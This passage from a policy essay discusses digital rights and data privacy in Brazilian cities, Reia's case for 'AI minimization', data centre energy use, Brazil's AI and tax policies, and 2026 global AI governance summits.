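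Rio's census is an example of this going wrong. The published results gave only names, which expose people most, and left out working conditions, which would have been more useful for policy. The organizers gave their report to the mayor, the councillors and the culture department when relations with them were fairly good. In 2017 a new mayor, Marcelo Crivella, took office, cut the culture budget and cracked down on informal work. Reia's account mentions no misuse of the list, but the performers had no way to take it back.

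Reia, Leach and Li (2025) consider visibility and privacy together in a later report, *Trans Digital Rights*. They ask what digital rights centred on the needs of gender-diverse communities would look like. They describe the growing attacks on trans rights as part of a coordinated global agenda, and argue that responses to these attacks can also inform debates on reproductive rights and freedom of expression.

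The tension between being counted and being exposed is sharper for trans people than for buskers. If a census leaves out gender identity, health planners have little data on trans people, but a record that names a trans person could help a hostile official find them. It makes sense to treat privacy as a condition of being counted, because people who fear exposure will avoid the count or give false answers. Lucas's bandmates, for example, refused to identify themselves to the inspector.

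One practical step is to publish totals without names. Tá na Rua could have reported how many people performed in each district and what they earned. Totals protect small groups less well. Ville-Marie gave permits to nine balloon sculptors in 2016, and a table breaking them down by age and nationality would identify most of them. Some help also requires names. When the pandemic emptied the streets, Rio's artists needed financial aid, which a city can't pay without a list of recipients. The people on that list then depend on the city to use it only for that purpose, as data protection law requires.

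The most useful missing data on facial recognition concern the police. A public counter outside the Smart Sampa monitoring centre, called the "prisonometer", shows a live count of the people the system has helped to jail. The city could also publish how many people it has detained by mistake, with totals by race. These totals would not reveal anyone's identity, and they would help to settle whether the software makes more mistakes with Black people, which CESeC's arrest figures cannot do.

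## Local capacity, participation and using less AI

Error figures from a police camera system are of little use unless people outside the police can interpret them and city officials can act on them. Reia and Cruz end their work on smart-washing with proposals to build this capacity. They want training for civil servants, independent funding for civil society groups, journalists and universities, controls on lobbying, and permanent ways for residents to take part in decisions about digital infrastructure. In a separate essay, Reia goes further and argues for using and buying less AI.

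### Staff, researchers and residents

A city with no one who can judge a technology proposal has to rely on the firm making it, as happened with the master plans. Reia and Cruz also warn of consultancies that sell compliance with data protection law but leave no lasting system behind. A trained official could at least ask what the city will be able to do for itself after the consultant leaves. The training proposal is brief, though, and does not specify the cost or what the training would cover. For the smallest towns, a shared team of lawyers and security specialists would be cheaper than separate staff and would have more bargaining power.

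Even a city with skilled staff has limited power over a supplier it can't replace. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, assessed how well governments in 135 countries protect people from harm by AI. Where governments had a policy, the researchers found evidence that it was being carried out in 55 percent of cases overall, but in only 45 percent in the Global South. Binding rules made up 22 percent of the South's policies and 58 percent of the North's. A good part of that gap is due to the EU's AI Act, which counts for every member state. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, rejects the idea that the South simply lacks expertise. Peru, for example, has written one of the South's most comprehensive binding AI laws. Dhar argues that such countries lack bargaining power over technology they depend on.

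Entrance fees took up a significant part of Reia and Cruz's funding at the smart city fairs, where one ticket could cost more than the monthly minimum wage. They cite the high prices as one reason academic work rarely covers these events. A local reporter or neighbourhood association without a grant would probably not have attended, so research funders have a lot of influence over which sales pitches the public hears about.

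The authors write that, on their own side, some digital rights groups' dependence on technology companies and foundations has helped turn the field into a specialist niche that grows along with the technologies it criticizes. Their own fieldwork began with a foundation grant, so "independent" has to mean more than not funded by a vendor.

They do not say where the money should come from. Brazil has a useful precedent in NIC.br, which registers .br web addresses and uses the fees to pay for regular surveys of internet use. NIC.br was their source for the number of municipalities that had not begun to comply with the LGPD, a figure it could produce without asking a company or foundation for money. Investigative journalism has no comparable income, although in 2021 Idec and the news agency Agência Pública offered grants to reporters covering unequal internet access.

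*Artificial Intelligence in the City* (2022), a collection Reia edited with Ana Brandusescu, already dealt with civic engagement and public trust. Reia and Cruz cite it when they argue that private talks between companies and officials leave residents no real opportunity to take part. They also worry that officials can co-opt public consultations. A single consultation, like the one Campinas held, covers only the original plan. Under a continuing arrangement, residents would also have a say when a contract came up for renewal or when the city wanted to use its traffic cameras for policing. Such arrangements are rare, and only 36 of the 135 countries in the index have working mechanisms for civil society groups to take part in governing AI.

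### Why less could count as progress

Reia's four-page essay *AI Minimization as Technological Progress* appeared in Reia, Forelle and Wang's *Reimagining AI for Environmental Justice and Creativity* (2025), which grew out of a workshop at the University of Virginia. The essay is closer to a manifesto than to a policy design.

It begins with two Indigenous activists, Sheila Watt-Cloutier and Ailton Krenak. Watt-Cloutier describes Inuit communities in the Arctic that see the climate crisis every day, while environmental justice remains an abstraction for most people. Krenak's people live along Brazil's Doce river, which a collapsed mining dam polluted in 2015. Krenak questions the legitimacy of universities, museums and international organizations that are supposed to protect humanity's heritage while mining destroys the planet. Both writers see their peoples as inseparable from the land.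 Reia takes from them the idea that environmental justice should be central to how we think about technology, rather than a separate, later concern.

Reia then turns to progress. Media scholars have found that old technologies often survive, are put to new uses or come back, although Western societies tend to think of innovation as new devices making old ones obsolete. Reia also cites the philosopher Yuk Hui, who holds that the acceleration of recent decades has caused cultural, environmental, social and political destruction. If acceleration does such harm, slowing down can be an improvement, and a society that manages with less AI may have made progress.

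This is a good argument against assuming that less technology is always a step backwards. It doesn't show that cities now use too much AI, which would require evidence about particular systems. Hui's book came out in 2016 and is about technology in general.

Reia offers five starting points for a global agenda:

- **Less adoption.** Governments should check strictly whether they need AI before they use it.
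- **Fossil-free infrastructure.** Data centres should run on renewable energy, and AI should stop serving oil and gas companies.
- **Destruction assessment.** This would replace the usual assessments of risk and impact, and would allow AI only where its benefits outweigh the destruction it causes.
- **Sovereignty.** Countries and peoples at the margins should have a voice and be able to protect their territories, with attention to mineral, technological, geopolitical and Indigenous sovereignty.
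- **Non-Western perspectives.** AI policy should draw on non-Western communities and people who defend land.

The demand for renewable energy is the least controversial. According to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked AI companies to switch fully to renewables by 2030. But Reia quotes Krenak's view that no company on earth is sustainable, whatever it says. A solar-powered data centre still needs mined metals, so on Krenak's view clean electricity can only be a minimum. The destruction assessment therefore matters more than the switch to renewables.

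### Assessing one purchase

The following example is invented, because the essay does not work through a case. A Brazilian city's clinics book 100,000 appointments a year, and patients miss 20,000 of them. A company offers an AI service that would phone patients to confirm or rebook. It would cost BRL 900,000 a year, and the company expects it to cut missed appointments to 14,000. Text message reminders would cost BRL 50,000 a year and cut missed appointments to 15,000.

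Reia first asks whether AI is the best solution. The phone service would save 1,000 more appointments than the text messages for an extra BRL 850,000, or BRL 850 per additional appointment. The city could probably find a better use for that money, and would turn down the offer before measuring any destruction.

Now suppose many patients can't read the messages, so the city seriously considers the phone service. The company reports that the calls would use two megawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly as much as one Brazilian household. The city would also need to know about water for cooling, the mining and disposal of computer chips, and what happens to recordings of patients discussing their health. It would probably have to rely on the company's own account for much of this. Adams and colleagues found that very few governments require anyone to disclose AI's energy or water use.

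Even if the figures were complete, the essay provides no common unit for comparing a household's electricity use, a leaked medical record and 6,000 kept appointments. It also doesn't specify who should measure the damage or make the decision. The health department wants the service and the company wants the contract, while the people living near the mine or data centre may be in another country. If the city decides alone, it has little reason to give those people's losses much weight.

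Another difficulty is that thousands of medical appointments would almost always outweigh one household's electricity, so almost no small purchase would be rejected for its energy use, even if all of them together required new power stations. A limit on total energy use would deal with this better than judging each contract separately, but the essay doesn't propose one.

Local capacity is also a problem. Some Brazilian municipalities have skipped the risk assessments that the LGPD already requires, and a destruction assessment would be harder. Reia's presumption against buying helps because a small town needs little expertise to say no. Requiring the seller to prove the need first would protect the town better than a long form that nobody on its staff can check.

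### Would poorer countries lose out?

Many of the governments that Reia's agenda is meant to help want more AI. The G77, a bloc of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) and asked for computing capacity, financing and technology. South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) supports a Global Fund on AI to help pay for infrastructure in developing countries. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* reports that the Secretary-General has called for a $3 billion fund.

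Okolo and Raji (2026) note in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the United States has almost half the world's data centres, while only 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet. If every country cut its use of AI by the same proportion, the United States would keep its relative lead. A rural clinic without a specialist would also lose more by giving up a diagnostic tool than a hospital with ten specialists would.

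Reia doesn't call for equal cuts, and a strict test of need could well favour the rural clinic. But the essay never says that poorer countries may expand their use while richer ones reduce theirs. Two coalitions of civil society groups come closer in a joint statement published by the African digital policy organization CIPESA (2026). They apply to AI a principle from climate negotiations, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which the countries most responsible for a problem carry more of the burden. They want a moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, including remote biometric recognition, and a public computing facility open to researchers from developing countries. This seems a better policy than minimizing AI use in general because it specifies which AI to stop and which to build.

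Some uses of AI also serve the people Reia wants policymakers to listen to. In the same volume as Reia's essay, Mehan Jayasuriya of the Mozilla Foundation describes a project the foundation funded in coastal Kenya, where residents were worried about a proposed nuclear reactor in a marine reserve. A local environmental group used computer vision to count species in hours of divers' footage. After the project and the group's wider campaign, the regulator acknowledged that the site was important and that the plan needed a formal environmental study. This use of AI would probably pass a destruction assessment easily.

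But governments don't speak for everyone in the South. A minister may want computing power without residents wanting cameras on their street. Rachel Adams, who leads the South Africa-based centre behind the Global Index, said at a summit in India, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down", according to Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*. Tonga has taken a middle course. Its government is moving services online but has also assessed the country's readiness, including the risks and possible gains, Global Issues reports. Samoa, Vanuatu and Fiji have carried out similar assessments. These resemble Reia's test of need but don't start with a presumption against the technology.

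### Pricing the damage instead

Jonathan Colmer, an economist at the University of Virginia, proposes a different remedy in Reia and colleagues' volume: including environmental damage in the prices of energy and water. Colmer argues that this would give firms a reason to become more efficient, and that it makes no sense to single out AI because nearly everything people produce has environmental costs that the buyer doesn't fully pay. Colmer puts data centres at 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity use and notes that this share had stayed fairly stable even though internet traffic had grown 25-fold since 2010.

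Those figures come from 2023 and no longer describe the trend. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, still only around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. But their consumption had grown by about 12 percent a year since 2017, so efficiency gains are no longer holding it steady. The agency expected consumption to more than double by 2030, when it would make up just under 3 percent of the total.

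One reason, according to Anne Pasek, another contributor, is that more efficient chips make computing cheaper, so people buy more of it. Pricing could deal with that by making buyers pay for the damage the extra demand causes. World averages also hide local strain, and Pasek reports that data centres are on course to use a third of Ireland's electricity. Tamara Kneese, also a contributor, points to noise, asthma from air pollution and higher household bills, which measurements of energy and water use don't cover.

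Reia and Colmer would both accept AI where its benefits exceed its full costs, so they agree more than their remedies suggest. Colmer would set the right prices and leave most decisions to buyers, with separate rules for problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Reia wants somebody to justify each use first. The right price may be enough for an office chatbot, but it clearly isn't enough for police facial recognition, because a higher electricity bill doesn't help a man whom the police have wrongly pulled out of a football crowd.

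### Sovereignty and Brazil's data centres

Brazil gets nearly 90 percent of its electricity from renewable sources, so a data centre there can come close to meeting Reia's demand for fossil-free power. That clean energy also makes the country attractive to companies that want to build more data centres, which can work against minimization.

Pursuing sovereignty can also increase the use of AI. In 2024, the Brazilian government presented a national AI plan that proposed investing about BRL 23 billion over four years. It included a supercomputer meant to rank among the world's five most powerful and AI models trained on Portuguese. If the plan works, Brazil will depend less on foreign suppliers but use more AI. To defend the plan on Reia's terms, one would have to show that the new systems replaced foreign ones or met a need that nothing simpler could.

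Redata, a special tax regime for data centres, is harder to defend on either ground. The government introduced it by provisional measure in September 2025. It suspended federal taxes on equipment for companies that used clean energy, stayed within a water-use limit and, as a general rule, reserved at least 10 percent of their computing capacity for the Brazilian market. A company could sell most of the rest abroad. In that case, Brazil would give up tax revenue and supply land, water and power without gaining much control over the technology. Bruno Bioni, Mariana Rielli and Rafael Zanatta, writing for Data Privacy Brasil, argue that such tax incentives should depend on giving communities access to environmental information. Residents would need that information to assess any destruction.

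The two aims sometimes coincide. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) cites a study that found Brazil spent more than $200 million of public money on Google products in three and a half years. Not all of that was for AI, but cancelling unneeded purchases would save resources and reduce dependence on a foreign company.

Two kinds of sovereignty that Reia lists, mineral and Indigenous, can also conflict. Brazil signed an agreement with India on exploring for critical minerals in February 2026, while President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was in New Delhi. Greater national control over minerals can mean less control for the Indigenous people who live above them. Reia doesn't say which kind of sovereignty should prevail, but the essay's debt to Krenak suggests that it should be Indigenous sovereignty.

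### Southern participants in New Delhi and Geneva

Lula attended the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits to be held in the Global South. Brazil wanted the United Nations to lead on AI rules, but Dias reports that the final declaration mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism. Brazil did sign a digital partnership with India. Lula gave a speech attacking the concentration of power in technology, then met Google's chief executive and discussed attracting investment in data centres.

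Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI Governance* criticizes the summit. Civil society groups had no structured way to influence the text, and the declaration left out the results of a working group on security that Brazil had chaired with Japan. Companies were much more prominent. Google announced $15 billion for AI infrastructure and Microsoft $17.5 billion. Dias also cites an account of executives and heads of state meeting behind closed doors, as mayors and vendors did in Curitiba's VIP room. According to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, people left off the main agenda increasingly meet at parallel events.

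South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) is more favourable, arguing that the summit showed how developing countries' needs can be central to the global agenda. The two assessments are compatible, since the summit gave a prominent place to the investment and infrastructure that many Southern governments wanted, while Southern campaigners got very little of the influence they wanted over the rules.

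The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, was more inclusive. It drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, and El Salvador co-chaired it with Estonia. Attending still cost money, and in April the G77 had asked for travel support for developing countries' representatives. Ticket prices create a smaller version of the same obstacle at Brazil's fairs.

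The Dialogue produced a chairs' summary, which can't oblige anyone to fund anything. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs saw growing agreement on building "capacity, not access alone" and on the need for sustained investment. This sounds like Reia and Cruz's proposal, but the G77's version of capacity consists mainly of institutions such as regulators, universities and public administrations. Reia and Cruz also want to fund journalists and campaigners who will criticize those institutions.

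Human rights divided the participants. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) points out that the G77 statement never mentions them. Uruguay delivered that statement for the bloc but referred to human rights law in its own, so a common Southern position can hide differences between countries. The chairs' areas of agreement list AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications, but not its environmental ones, and they don't mention using less AI.

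The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland will host the next summit that year. Data Privacy Brasil's *From Participation to Agenda-Setting* recommends learning from NETmundial, two internet governance conferences in 2014 and 2024 that tried to give civil society a real role. Brazil hosted both in São Paulo, so richer countries could learn from its experience with civil society participation.
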